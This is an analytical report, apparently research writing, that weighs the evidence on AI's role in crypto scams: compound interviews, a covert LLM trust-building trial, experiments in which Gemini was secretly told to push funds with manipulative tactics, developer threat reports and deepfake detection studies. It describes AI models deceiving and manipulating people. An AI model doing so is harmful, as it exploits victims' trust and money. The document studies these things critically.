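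Operations with a visible payment link to an AI vendor took an average of $3.2 million, about 4.5 times the $719,000 average for those without one. Their median daily revenue was $4,838, compared with $518, and they received an average of 35.1 transfers a day, compared with 3.89. Burns Koven interpreted the higher number of transfers as a sign that AI helps scammers manage more victims at once, and the larger sums as a sign that it makes the bigger scams more persuasive.

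Neither conclusion follows from the comparison. A large syndicate has more staff, more victims and more money for equipment, so it would buy more tools of every kind even if some of them didn't help. In a hypothetical group of 100 operations, ten large ones take $5 million each and 90 small ones take $500,000 each. If eight of the large operations and nine of the small ones bought AI that added nothing to their takings, the buyers would still average about $2.6 million and the others about $610,000. That gap of 4.3 times is close to the one Chainalysis found.

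The testimony contains evidence that something like this is happening. Scams that used phishing kits, which are ready-made packages for building fake websites and sending messages, were 688 times "more effective in dollar terms" than regular scams, and those that bought social media accounts in bulk were 238 times more effective. Professional operations are probably more likely to buy kits, and the comparison group probably includes many small or failed scams, so the kits alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap. The AI gap comes from the same kind of comparison, so it needs the same caution.

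High takings could also come before the purchase and explain it, since an operation that has just had a profitable month can afford face-swapping software. An operation with thousands of transactions is also more likely to be linked to AI than one with a dozen, because an analyst has more chances to find a payment to an AI vendor. Burns Koven acknowledges that many scammers buy AI tools through ordinary payment channels, which leave no trace on the blockchain, so some of the operations in the "no link" group must use AI. If AI raises takings, these operations would make the measured gap smaller than the true effect.

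Dividing daily revenue by daily transfers tests the claim about persuasion, though only roughly, because the calculation mixes a median with an average. The result is about $138 per transfer for operations with a link and $133 for the others. This suggests that the linked operations received many more payments but not much larger ones. AI could have helped them win over more people, but a bigger workforce or a better list of phone numbers would have produced the same pattern.

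Estimates of total scam revenue differ too much to calculate the share that involves AI. Chainalysis had identified at least $14 billion in cryptocurrency scam payments for 2025 and expected its total to pass $17 billion, while TRM Labs identified $35 billion for the same year. TRM Labs also reported that AI-enabled scam activity rose by roughly 500 per cent over a year, but this does not establish a share either, because a very small amount can still be small after growing sixfold. The company acknowledges that its most dramatic figure, a 400-fold jump in reported AI-scam losses between the first and second quarters of 2026, is weak because it depended on a tiny base and one very large report.

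Both companies sell tracing tools to governments and financial institutions, and a growing threat from AI helps their sales. Independent researchers would need access to the companies' data to check whether the gap remains in a fair comparison.

### The data that would settle the share

IC3 could remove much of the ambiguity by changing its form to ask separately whether the scam advertised an AI product, whether the victim saw a video of a famous person, whether the other party seemed automated, and whether the victim had used a chatbot to check the offer. Analysts could also sort a random sample of the 4,356 investment complaints from 2025 by the same questions. That would be cheap, and it would show how many of the complaints concerned a fake trading bot.

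To measure AI use that victims never notice, investigators need records from the scammers' side, because better complaint forms would not capture it. When an AI developer bans a scam network, it may have the web addresses and cryptocurrency wallets that the scammers pasted into their requests. IC3 could search its complaints for those addresses and wallets and add up the matching losses, which would give a minimum for losses in which scammers had definitely used a model. Computers seized from scam compounds could provide evidence of open-weight model use. To estimate the share of all losses that involve AI, investigators would need records from a representative set of operations, including any that did not use AI, because cases found through developers' bans would always involve it.

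To measure how much AI adds to scammers' takings, Chainalysis could follow each operation from before its first payment to an AI vendor until well afterwards, and compare it with operations of similar size and growth that had not yet bought AI. This would account for differences in size, but a syndicate might buy AI in the same month that it hires 50 people, and the comparison could not separate the two effects. The sudden disappearance of an AI vendor would provide a stronger test. If its customers' takings fell relative to those of similar scammers, the tool had probably been earning them money. Such interruptions may be hard to find. After Telegram removed accounts belonging to Huione, a marketplace where scammers bought services, its vendors carried on elsewhere with little disruption, according to Burns Koven.

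Chainalysis already tracks payments to romance-baiting scams, and this data could help show how much of the loss involves AI. Since about 2022, payments have dropped noticeably during the seven-day Chinese New Year holiday, presumably because the people who run the scams take time off. If software took over more of the conversations, the annual dip should become shallower, although some of it might remain because money launderers also take the holiday off.

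## Whether language models make scam conversations more effective or only cheaper

A language model can make a scam conversation more effective, by making the target more likely to pay, and cheaper, by letting the same staff talk to more people in more languages. Interviews with scam workers and the records of AI developers give good evidence that scammers use models to save effort. The evidence that models persuade more targets than people do comes mainly from an experiment with 22 participants, none of whom had money at stake.

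### How scam workers use language models

Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them survivors of trafficking. The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers found them through charities, survivor networks and existing contacts, and for safety they took notes instead of recording the interviews.

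The Myanmar division had about 300 staff, and 87 per cent of them, roughly 260 people, started conversations and built trust. The remaining 13 per cent managed the operation, ran its technical systems, laundered the money and handled the final extraction. Trafficking victims sketched the floor plans, and personnel staff confirmed the headcount. The paper's abstract applies the 87 per cent figure to "scam labor" in general, but one division is too little evidence for that claim.

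The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024. All 34 insiders they interviewed from then on reported using ChatGPT in their daily work, and 30 of them reached it through a VPN, which hides a user's location. Insiders described strict instructions to avoid Chinese models for fear of Chinese government surveillance.

Most of this use was copying and pasting. An operator might paste in a rough draft and ask the model to rewrite it in the style of an "upper-class professional" or translate it into Arabic, Spanish or Italian. Operators also pasted in a victim's latest messages, or the whole conversation, and asked for a reply. Fewer than 35 per cent of the 34 described more ambitious pilots, in which a model varied the opening "wrong number" text or helped one worker answer several victims at once. Ling Li, one of the paper's authors, told Fortune (2025) that AI was already writing and sending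 the first messages in some scam centres. But people still ran the trust-building stage and the final extraction.

These interviews are good evidence of how the compounds use ChatGPT, at least in the places these 34 people knew, but much weaker evidence of how it affects victims. One syndicate's AI specialist said that using models "saves us time and makes our scripts more convincing". A worker can easily notice that a message takes less time to write, but cannot know whether the victim would have paid without the polishing.

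Scam workers have little time for each target, so saving time is valuable. Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man whom traffickers took to a scam centre in Myanmar, had four days to make each victim fall in love with "Ella", a 28-year-old Singaporean. *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026), an Associated Press investigation published by ABC News, reports that he chatted with more than 100 people on a typical shift while supervisors walked among the desks with electric batons. Even a 16-hour shift would have left less than ten minutes for each person. Records he smuggled out listed some 50,000 targets in at least 17 countries in one month, so he can have given most of them very little attention.

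Koorimannil worked with software built on American AI models. *Deceptive by Design* (2026), a report by the Washington non-profit C4ADS, which worked with the Associated Press, examines two sets of such tools from compounds in Myanmar and the Philippines. One, KT Smart Translation, combines four translation services, including ChatGPT, to cover more than 100 languages. It also translates the chat logs into Chinese so that overseers can follow them. Its built-in chatbot, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-4, stores what users tell it about a profession and suggests replies that someone in that profession might give.

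This could help with scams like the one a former compound worker named Okindo described to reporters. He posed as a wealthy investor and wrote to American estate agents he found on property websites. His bosses wanted at least two agents a day to deposit money, according to Insurance Journal's *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’* (2025). Estate agents talk to property investors for a living, so a worker who knew nothing about the business would need help to pose as an investor convincingly.

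The other set of tools included SCRM Champion, which showed accounts from 15 platforms, including WhatsApp and Telegram, on one screen. It used OpenAI's API to suggest or automate replies, and it let workers pass a target to a colleague. A companion program, CloudSeven, used AI to report on workers' behaviour at their desks, which reduces the syndicate's supervision work but does not help persuade victims.

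C4ADS inspected code and advertising and interviewed scammers, so it can establish what the software could do. It is more cautious about the effect, writing that the chatbots "likely" help scammers deceive people. TRM Labs calculated for the Associated Press that scammers who bought the tools took in tens of millions of dollars, but that total does not show how much the same scammers would have taken without them.

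The saving also depends on what the model replaces. Hughes and colleagues found that romance fraudsters on underground forums were trying to use AI to deal with more victims at once, but often still relied on "packs" of ready-made messages and pictures, which long predate ChatGPT. A scammer who can paste the same greeting into a thousand chats gains little from a model that writes a new one each time, but gains more once victims ask questions that the script does not cover.

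### The seven-day WhatsApp trial

Gressel and colleagues also ran an experiment to test whether a model could build trust better than a person. They recruited volunteers from a university community for a study of how people form relationships online. Each participant exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners for seven days and had to spend at least 15 minutes a day on each. The researchers did not tell participants that one partner was an LLM.

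The human and LLM partners both followed an agenda based on scammers' playbooks but kept the conversations platonic. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training. The LLM partner used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet for conversation and OpenAI's GPT-4o mainly for summaries and management. Software around the models broke long replies into short bursts, added small typing errors and waited a few minutes before answering. It also kept daily summaries so the model could refer to earlier conversations, and restarted the chat after a long silence if the participant seemed open to it.

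On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The request stood in for a scammer sending a victim to a fake trading platform. Participants then completed questionnaires about how much they trusted each partner.

Participants trusted the LLM more than the human. The p-value for the overall score was 0.007, so a difference at least this large would occur about seven times in 1,000 if people trusted the two equally. The gap was clearest for emotional trust and a feeling of connection. Scores for reliability and on a scale designed for online communities were also higher for the LLM, but those differences were not statistically significant at the usual threshold. In the app requests, 46 per cent of participants did what the LLM asked and 18 per cent did what the human asked.

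With 22 participants, those percentages mean that about ten people installed the app the LLM suggested and four installed the one the human suggested. How easily chance could explain the gap depends on how many people installed both. If all four who followed the human's suggestion also followed the LLM's, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 3 per cent of the time. If none of them did, the figure would be about 18 per cent. The result on trust is therefore firmer than the result on compliance, although compliance is closer to what a scammer wants.

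The two partners also recommended different apps, the human a puzzle game and the LLM a productivity tool, each with its own pretext. Some participants may have had more use for a productivity tool. Having each partner recommend each app to half of the participants would have removed this problem.

The choice of human partners matters even more. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that their staff lacked the months of practice that real scammers have and the fear that drives people in forced labour. They describe the staff's performance as a conservative estimate of what a syndicate can do. If so, the LLM's lead would be smaller over experienced scammers than over the staff, and might disappear. But a worker like Koorimannil, with more than 100 people to answer in a shift, could hardly have given each one as much attention as the university staff could. We cannot tell from the trial which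 of these differences is larger.

Participants sent between 70 and 80 per cent of their messages to the LLM. One called it "a very good listener", and another found its company "almost addictive". Part of its success may therefore have come from its availability and attentive replies rather than any special skill with words. A human could provide the same attention by talking to fewer people, but a syndicate would then lose conversations. To this extent the two explanations overlap, since a model can be more effective because it costs little to have it give each person more attention.

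Participants were required to take part for 15 minutes a day, which removed one of a scammer's main difficulties, that most strangers stop replying. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled in the main study withdrew, which the researchers attributed to lack of time or interest, so the results describe only those who stayed. Participants also had reason to feel safe, because they had joined a university study and were asked to install a free app, which is very different from being asked to send $20,000 to a trading website.

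Once the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified it, compared with about 11 expected from guessing. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, since nearly everyone who had voiced a doubt during the week had accepted the partner's explanation. Even so, the LLM must have left clues. Seven days may be too short for enough of them to accumulate, whereas many romance-baiting scams last for months.

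Other limitations could make the trial understate the threat. The participants were mostly well educated and probably knew more about technology than many victims do. Developers have also released much more capable models since Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

The trial also had no group in which a person used ChatGPT to help write the messages. All 34 insiders worked this way, so the trial did not test the practice for which the interviews provide the best evidence. Comparing trained staff with and without ChatGPT, using the same app and the same number of conversations, would come closer to measuring what the compounds gain from it now.

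Later writers have sometimes left out these limits. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026), a paper on AI and fraud, cites the 46 and 18 per cent figures as "direct empirical evidence" that generative AI already outperforms human operators, although the human operators in the trial had never run a scam.

### Newer experiments on persuasion

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger set of experiments, with a little money at stake. Its nine studies tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, and covered public policy, health and finance. Most of the researchers, if not all, worked at Google DeepMind, which develops the model.

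Participants in the finance studies believed they were trying out an AI investment platform. They divided an imaginary sum, $1,000 in the American version, between a steady fund and a riskier one. About two-thirds then discussed the choice with the model, which had secret instructions to promote one of the funds. The rest read information cards that also favoured one fund. Afterwards everyone divided the money again and could stake a real bonus of about a dollar on the result.

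People who talked to the model were more likely to move towards the fund it favoured, and more likely to stake some of their bonus. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as false urgency, with half of these people, and gave it the same secret goal but told it not to deceive the other half. The manipulative version was better at strengthening a preference people already had, but there was no significant difference between the two versions in changing people's minds or getting them to stake money. If the same holds in fraud, a scammer could benefit considerably from a model that argues for a bad investment without manipulative tactics.

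The experiment compared a conversation with a set of cards, so it cannot show whether a model persuades better than a person. The participants also knew they were talking to an AI. This is true of victims who are offered an AI adviser, but not of those who believe they have met "Ella". Conversation did not always have the advantage, since in the health studies the version instructed not to deceive strengthened people's existing preferences less than the cards did. Results in India usually differed from those in Britain and the United States, so these findings may not hold for scams that reach victims in dozens of countries.

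*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with human persuaders who had a financial incentive. People took an online quiz for a reward while either Claude or a human tried to talk them into a particular answer. Claude was more persuasive, whether it argued for the right answer or the wrong one, but its persuasiveness faded over repeated interactions, while the humans' did not. If the same happened in romance baiting, a model's advantage would be greatest in the first conversations and smallest near the request for money. However, a quiz is very different from a courtship, and participants in the WhatsApp trial were still keen on the LLM after a week.

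*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025) tested a simpler kind of fraud on older people. The researchers sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 senior volunteers, and 11 per cent fell for them. This shows that AI-written fraud can work on the people many scammers prefer to target, but not that the emails worked better than ones a person would have written. A single email also involves no relationship between the scammer and the victim.

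Some official statements go well beyond what these experiments support. INTERPOL (2026) reports that AI-enhanced fraud is "4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods". Chainalysis found the same multiple when it compared scam operations with and without payments to AI vendors, but it measured takings, not profit. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* describes the gap as "the same operation reaching more people and converting more of them", although Chainalysis had compared different operations.

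### What developers can learn from scammers' prompts

The network that OpenAI described in July 2026, probably operating in or around Poipet, Cambodia, used ChatGPT at nearly every stage. Its members created dating personas and used them to introduce investments in cryptocurrency and gold. They translated and wrote messages to targets on WhatsApp and Telegram, and made images of passports, share-purchase confirmations and a trading screen. In the messages, they promised guaranteed returns and told targets to keep the conversations secret.

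The network also used ChatGPT to make job adverts for "chatters" in Poipet, with flights, meals and accommodation included. This suggests that it had not fully automated its conversations, since it was still recruiting people to chat. Other users kept records of workers' debts, fines and salary deductions, and some conversations mentioned apparent detention and escape attempts, though OpenAI could not determine any individual's circumstances.

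Scammers used ChatGPT mainly for translation in two of OpenAI's other cases. In one, which OpenAI calls False Witness, scammers probably in Cambodia posed as American lawyers who could recover money lost to earlier scams. They invented at least six law firms and asked for advance payments, including a 15 per cent "service fee". OpenAI found that they mostly used ChatGPT to translate messages to and from targets, sometimes asking for "American English" or a lawyer's style. Good English probably helped, since a New York lawyer who wrote badly would arouse suspicion. But the scammers also had fake bar membership cards and a website imitating the FBI's complaint centre, and either could have done more than good English to convince a victim.

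OpenAI's *Operation “Wrong Number”* (2025) describes a network that offered high pay for trivial online tasks, and sometimes high returns on shares, and then asked for deposits. Its Chinese-speaking operators used OpenAI's models to translate conversations into languages including English, German, Swahili, Kinyarwanda and Haitian Creole. Hiring human translators for all of these languages would have been difficult, so the models probably let the network approach people it otherwise would not have. The first messages on WhatsApp and Telegram were routine and did not appear to come from OpenAI's models. The operators could send the same introduction to everyone and needed translation only when someone replied.

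A few operations relied on the model more heavily. According to OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025), one Cambodian group had ChatGPT write detailed biographies of fake investment experts and then messages in their voices. Its members often pasted in a target's reply and asked the model to continue the conversation in character. This is close to automating the persuasion, although a worker still moved each message between ChatGPT and the target.

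Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a Telegram bot, with more than 10,000 monthly users, that sold access to several AI models to people running romance scams. The bot advertised Anthropic's Claude as a "high EQ model", meaning one with emotional intelligence. Users could, for example, ask it to compliment a victim. The bot's messages were mainly in Chinese, and its features covered targets in the United States, Japan and South Korea.

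The bot's popularity suggests that many scammers thought emotionally fluent replies were worth having, but it does not show that they were right. "High EQ" was a seller's advertising, and the number of users does not measure how many people were scammed. Anthropic says the bot lets people write persuasive messages in a language that is not their own, but that claim is about the text, not how victims responded to it.

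A developer can tell from prompts which languages a network works in, what roles its members play and which tasks they give the model. If scammers paste in incoming messages, the developer may also see signs that people have paid. In the Wrong Number case, OpenAI saw targets demanding refunds, which is better evidence of losses than a scammer's own claim of success.

Scammers' prompts are poor evidence of how often their scams succeed. The model's developer does not know whether a scammer sent the suggested reply, and it does not see targets who never answered or whom scammers handled without the model. OpenAI estimated from the Poipet network's own communications that the network may have dealt with hundreds of targets, but could not verify claims that some had lost thousands of dollars. Workers who face punishment for missing a quota also have a reason to exaggerate in the reports they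 ask ChatGPT to write.

The large share of translation requests does not prove that translation contributes most to the scammers' takings. A worker may need a new translation for every message but can use one invented biography in hundreds of conversations.

For the same reason, OpenAI's phrase "scaling and efficiency tool" accurately describes what most scammers asked AI for but does not rule out an effect on victims. A good translation saves the scammer time and may also remove odd phrases that would have made a victim suspicious, but the prompt looks the same either way. Developers could learn a little more from the chat histories that scammers paste in, which contain messages generated by their models as well as other messages. They could compare how targets responded to each kind, though they would still miss the people who stopped replying.

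Targets use the models too. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it for scams. This comparison makes the company look better than it should, because one request from a scammer can produce a message for thousands of people. Still, the models can also make a victim less likely to pay.

### What a better or cheaper conversation is worth

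A simple formula shows why the distinction matters to a syndicate:

Profit per target = (chance of paying × amount) − cost

This example and its figures are invented. Each target who pays loses $20,000. A worker persuades 0.2 per cent of targets and costs the syndicate $2 per target. A model costs $5 per target.

| Who runs the conversation | Chance of paying | Expected takings | Cost | Profit per target |
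|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | 0.2% | $40 | $2 | $38 |
| Model, equally persuasive | 0.2% | $40 | $5 | $35 |
| Model, somewhat more persuasive | 0.3% | $60 | $5 | $55 |
| Model, with the same relative lead as in the WhatsApp trial | 0.5% | $100 | $5 | $95 |

Raising the chance of a successful scam from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent adds an expected $20 per target, while the worker costs only $2 per target. With that improvement, the model would be the better choice at any cost below $22 per target. If the model is no more persuasive than the worker, the syndicate would do better to keep the worker.

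Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked labour was still cheaper than API use. In the example, the higher cost is a good reason to avoid the model only if the model adds very little to the chance of payment, because a rise from 0.2 to 0.215 per cent would cover the extra $3. So either the syndicates saw little improvement, or running a model cost them far more than in the example, or they had not worked out what an improvement would be worth.

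They may have had trouble measuring whether models brought in more paying victims. Suppose a syndicate gave 10,000 targets to workers and another 10,000 to a model. At the rates in the example, it would be comparing about 20 paying victims with about 30, and chance could easily produce that gap. The API bill, however, is easy to see. A manager could honestly report that models cost too much without knowing whether the extra revenue would have covered the cost.

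The copy-and-paste routine avoids much of this expense. Gressel and colleagues found that the compounds mostly used ordinary consumer accounts and had only begun to test the API. One account helps a worker with hundreds of messages, so it adds very little to the cost of each target. This may explain how all 34 insiders could use ChatGPT every day while their syndicates still considered full automation too expensive.

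Gressel and colleagues wrote that API costs were falling, but they did not say by how much or give figures for API or labour costs, so the insiders' comparison cannot be checked against actual prices. In the example, the price of using the model would have to fall by more than 60 per cent before an equally persuasive model became cheaper than the worker. A published price per word would not be enough to work out the cost of a conversation, which also depends on its length and the software around it. The LLM partner in the WhatsApp trial, for example, reread daily summaries and recent messages before each reply, and used further model calls for decisions such as whether to break a silence.

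Cheaper conversations could change who becomes a victim even if the models are no more persuasive than human scammers. Scammers currently drop people with little money early, because building trust takes so much work. In the example, a target who could lose only $1,000 brings in $2 on average, which just covers the cost of the worker. If that cost fell to 50 cents, the same target would yield a $1.50 profit, giving the syndicate a reason to continue the conversation.

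The cost of forced labour can change too. Compounds recover some of it by charging workers inflated prices, and one insider described a bill for "breathing seaside air". But syndicates must also pay for recruiters, buildings and protection from the local authorities, and a raid can destroy the whole investment. Cambodia's recent crackdown emptied many compounds and left thousands of foreign workers stranded in Phnom Penh, according to NPR's *Freed from Cambodia's scam compounds, trafficking victims face a new crisis* (2026).

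Syndicates still use people on a very large scale. The UN human rights office estimated that at least 300,000 people from 66 countries were in forced scam work, according to JURIST's *UN calls human trafficking for cyber-scam operations a ‘wicked problem’*. C4ADS expects translation software to let compounds recruit workers regardless of their languages. But in July 2026 the head of the UN's migration agency said that recruiters were targeting people who spoke English well and often had degrees (UN News, 2026). Recruiters would have little reason to look for these skills if ChatGPT had made them worthless, although workers may also need English for phone and video calls.

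Recent construction also suggests that the builders of scam compounds still expect to fill them with workers. ABC News reported that satellite images show at least 25 new compounds deep inside Myanmar since a crackdown along the Thai border in autumn 2025.

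## Whether deepfaked endorsements bring in victims

Scammers use deepfaked endorsements to get a first response from potential victims. In recent experiments, many people could not reliably tell a deepfake from a real video. But none of the experiments or cases discussed below shows whether deepfakes bring in more victims than stolen photographs would. Encryption does not prevent platforms from reviewing these endorsements before they run, because they appear in public adverts.

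### How a faked endorsement works

Scammers use AI to copy the face or voice of a well-known investor, run the clip as a paid advert, and link it to a chat group or a website that leads to one. In India, the Rajasthan Police have warned of deepfake videos of prominent investors on Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and Telegram. People who respond end up in WhatsApp or Telegram groups full of fake testimonials and profit screenshots, as the news agency IANS reported in *AI Deepfakes & Fake Investment Apps* (2026).

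Many people look up an investment before they pay, and scammers prepare for this. Moneysmart's *An AI investment scam journey*, a guide from the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), explains that scammers use generative AI to produce fake news articles, websites and reviews, including YouTube reviews. They design this material to appear in search results and in AI systems' answers. A victim who sees a celebrity in an advert, searches for the product and finds several favourable articles may believe independent sources have confirmed the story, when the scammers wrote all of them. Asking a chatbot may not help if its answer draws on the same pages. ASIC advises people to check its register of licensed firms instead, where scammers cannot publish their own articles.

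The journey in the guide is fictitious, so it illustrates the method but is not evidence of how often it works. ASIC also reports removing more than 19,400 online scams in the 2025/26 financial year, up 182 per cent on the year before. That count includes phishing sites and other scams that may not have involved AI, and it would rise if ASIC searched for scams more actively.

The false articles may matter more than the video because the victim reads them when deciding whether to trust the offer. A scammer can make them cheaply with a language model and use them to support an advert with an ordinary photograph just as well as one with a deepfake.

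### Adverts, impersonated analysts and video calls

Scammers use faked identities in adverts that attract strangers, in groups where an "analyst" recommends trades, and in video calls with people who already have doubts or an emotional attachment.

Deepfaked adverts are well documented, but there is little documentation of their victims' losses. In December 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had done too little about scam adverts on Facebook and Instagram, a finding Meta rejects. The Commission said that millions of deceptive adverts had produced billions of impressions in the European Union, and gave AI-made impersonations of public figures promoting investments as an example, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026). An impression means only that an advert appeared on someone's screen, so the total is weak evidence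 of how many people lost money.

Individual cases, by contrast, tend to establish a loss but not that a deepfaked endorsement led to it. Love Ballymena's *Victim loses £250,000 after fake AI investment advert builds web of deception* (2026) reports that one victim lost the money after a "fake AI investment advert" led to contact on WhatsApp, remote access to the victim's computer and demands for more money. That phrase could describe an advert made with AI or an advert for a fake AI product. The Morocoin complaint does not tie any victim to a deepfake either. Deccan Chronicle's *Deepfake Ads of PM, CMS Used To Dupe Public* (2026) reports that fraudsters in India ran deepfake adverts of the prime minister and state chief ministers and that victims lost money, but those adverts promoted fake welfare schemes, not investments.

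Scammers impersonate analysts inside the chat. In *Social Media Pump-and-Dump Investment Scam*, the security company Group-IB reports finding more than 20 WhatsApp accounts posing as the same Australian economist. The scammers used deepfake adverts to bring people into WhatsApp groups, then promoted a Nasdaq-listed share. Group-IB estimated that this produced between $1.5 million and $3 million of coordinated buying, and that 500 to 3,000 victims could have been enough to move the price by more than 12 per cent.

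Those estimates imply purchases of between $500 and $6,000 per person, depending on which ends of the two ranges are combined. They measure purchases rather than losses. Group-IB's numbers call for some caution because it sells fraud detection and its summary gives Australia's investment losses as US$837.7 million, although the official figure is in Australian dollars. Scammers need only a name, a photograph and some knowledge of markets to pose as an economist in a text chat, so a deepfake adds nothing until someone asks to hear or see the economist.

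In October 2024 Hong Kong police raided an industrial unit in the Hung Hom district and arrested 27 people, whom they accused of using face-swapped video calls to lure men into fake cryptocurrency investments. Police put the losses at more than HK$360 million, or about US$46 million. The syndicate had run for more than a year, and its victims came from Hong Kong, mainland China, Taiwan and Singapore, among other places, according to RTHK's *'Syndicate used deepfake to defraud through romance'* (2024).

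Senior superintendent Fang Chi-kin said members of the syndicate contacted men on social media and sent them AI-generated photographs of an attractive, well-educated woman. He said the men later had video calls with her and still believed she was real. The Standard reported that most of the scammers were men, who used deepfake technology to pose as women. Without it, they would have had to avoid video calls or find a woman to take the calls.

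The ring still needed much human labour. It trained its scammers, hired digital media graduates as technical specialists, and kept a board ranking its most successful members, the best of whom had made US$266,000 in a month. Six university graduates allegedly set up the fake trading platforms, according to The Record's *Hong Kong police bust fraud ring that used face-swapping tech*. All of this comes from police statements made at the time of the arrests, before any trial. The police gave one total for the whole syndicate, without separating victims who had a video call from those who did not.

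In this case the deepfake helped keep the victims rather than attract them, since the men had been talking to "her" before any video call. Asking for a video call used to be a reasonable way to check a stranger's identity, so a victim who sees the face move and answer questions may trust the stranger more than if there had been no call.

### How well people spot deepfakes

The most demanding recent test comes from *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a collection of 271 real videos and 2,420 fakes made by seven recent AI video generators. Each video shows one person speaking to a camera, an audience or an interviewer. Student volunteers, mostly from technical universities, labelled clips as real or fake. Each session had 30 clips, half of them fake, drawn equally from DF26 and two older collections. The five-second clips had no sound, and participants could replay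 each one up to ten times. The researchers recorded 232 sessions from an estimated 118 people.

Participants spotted 52.6 per cent of the DF26 fakes, compared with 74.5 and 69.8 per cent of those in the older collections. They told DF26's fakes from its real videos better than Shykula and colleagues suggest in describing the result for fakes as barely above chance. Participants correctly recognised 76.0 per cent of the real videos and called the other 24 per cent fake. If they had been unable to tell the two apart, they would have called only about 24 per cent of the fakes fake as well. Their average accuracy over real and fake clips was about 64 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

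Participants could barely distinguish real videos from fakes made with LTX 2.3, though. Anyone can download this generator, which can turn a single still image into a video. Participants labelled only 25.2 per cent of its clips as fake, about the same as the 24 per cent for real videos. Scammers could use this kind of tool to animate a photograph of a famous investor. At the other extreme, participants spotted 76.5 per cent of the fakes from Grok Imagine, so detection depends heavily on the tool.

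Participants did better in two other studies. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), 195 participants made 780 judgements, of which 76 per cent were correct. They were wrong more often about deepfakes than about real videos, but felt equally confident about both. *You Can't Spot a Deepfake* (2026) asked 24 people whether the speaker in a video was the person named, which is closer to what someone watching a celebrity advert has to decide.

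| Study | Participants | Fakes spotted | Accuracy over real and fake videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shykula and colleagues, DF26 clips only | About 118 | 52.6% | About 64% |
| *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* | 195 | 72% | 76% |
| *You Can't Spot a Deepfake* | 24 | 73.3% | 80.8% |

The studies used different videos and tasks, so the gaps between their results do not measure how quickly deepfakes have improved. The comparison within DF26 is better evidence because the same people judged old and new fakes under the same conditions.

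All three probably overstate how alert people are when scrolling through Facebook. Participants knew they had to judge each video, whereas someone who sees an advert may never consider whether it is fake. But a silent five-second clip lacks clues that an advert might contain, such as a slightly wrong voice or an absurd promised return. A viewer who misses the deepfake can also still reject the offer.

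Even if the public were good at spotting deepfakes, scammers would still have plenty of prospects. If a million people saw an advert and 99 per cent of them recognised the fake, 10,000 would not, and the scammer needs only a few of those to join a group.

### Whether a deepfake works better than a photograph

The detection studies recorded what people thought of a video, but not how many clicked on an advert, joined a chat or sent money. Neither those studies nor the police and company accounts compared a deepfake with a photograph of the same celebrity alongside the same offer. Together, these sources show that scammers use deepfakes and that many viewers would be fooled, but the number of extra victims remains unknown.

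Some evidence suggests that an investment advert can attract inquiries without an endorsement. In November 2025 the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz ran test adverts on Facebook and Instagram that showed cash and cryptocurrency raining down on a man at his computer and asked viewers whether they wanted to earn 10 per cent a week. The adverts used no celebrity or cloned voice. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints his account. The adverts reached more than 20,000 people and within four days had drawn well over 100 clicks and more than three dozen inquiries, or roughly two inquiries for every thousand viewers. Horwitz told everyone who replied that the offer was a test, so it is not known how many would have paid.

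Scammers also continue to impersonate investors in ways that may not need AI. AsiaOne's *Beware of investment scams impersonating popular investors on Facebook, police warn* (2026) reports that Singapore's police warned in October 2026 about Facebook adverts that impersonated popular investors and led people through outside websites to WhatsApp chats and fake trading apps. The warning, as reported, does not mention deepfakes.

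A deepfake could still bring in more victims than a photograph. In a video, the investor can appear to name the group, explain the strategy and invite the viewer to join, and a scammer can produce the same speech in several languages. FINRA had noticed a move from photographs to deepfakes by 2024, which is weak evidence that scammers find deepfakes worthwhile, since anyone who buys adverts can see which ones people click on. But scammers might also have switched because deepfakes had become cheap enough to make even if they worked little or no better than photographs.

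Meta is well placed to test whether deepfaked endorsements bring in victims. Its advertising system already creates variations of an advert, tests them and directs money to the most successful. It offered Horwitz ten variations, with AI-generated people and new text such as "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" Among the scam adverts it has removed, the company could compare click rates for deepfakes and photographs of the same celebrity, with similar audiences and budgets. It would then need to match the clicks with later fraud complaints, because a deepfake might attract many curious people who never pay.

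### What Meta and Google check

Meta's software reviews the text, images and video of every advert. If it suspects a scam that uses a public figure's image, it compares the face with pictures from that person's Facebook and Instagram profiles. It blocks the advert if the faces match and it classifies the advert as a scam, as Meta's *Testing New Ways to Combat Scams and Help Restore Access* (2024) explains. A match alone is not enough because celebrities appear in many honest adverts.

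Face matching should work on a good deepfake as well as on a photograph, since both closely resemble the celebrity. This makes it more robust than software that looks for traces of AI generation. Shykula and colleagues tested nine such detectors, all trained on older fakes. The best scored 69.7 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, although one detector improved considerably against several commercial generators after training on newer fakes. Face matching only protects people Meta has enrolled, nearly 500,000 public figures by September 2025, so it cannot recognise an invented professor. Meta has also begun using it against Facebook accounts that impersonate public figures, and planned to add Instagram. Meta did not mention WhatsApp, where Group-IB found the fake economists, in its announcement.

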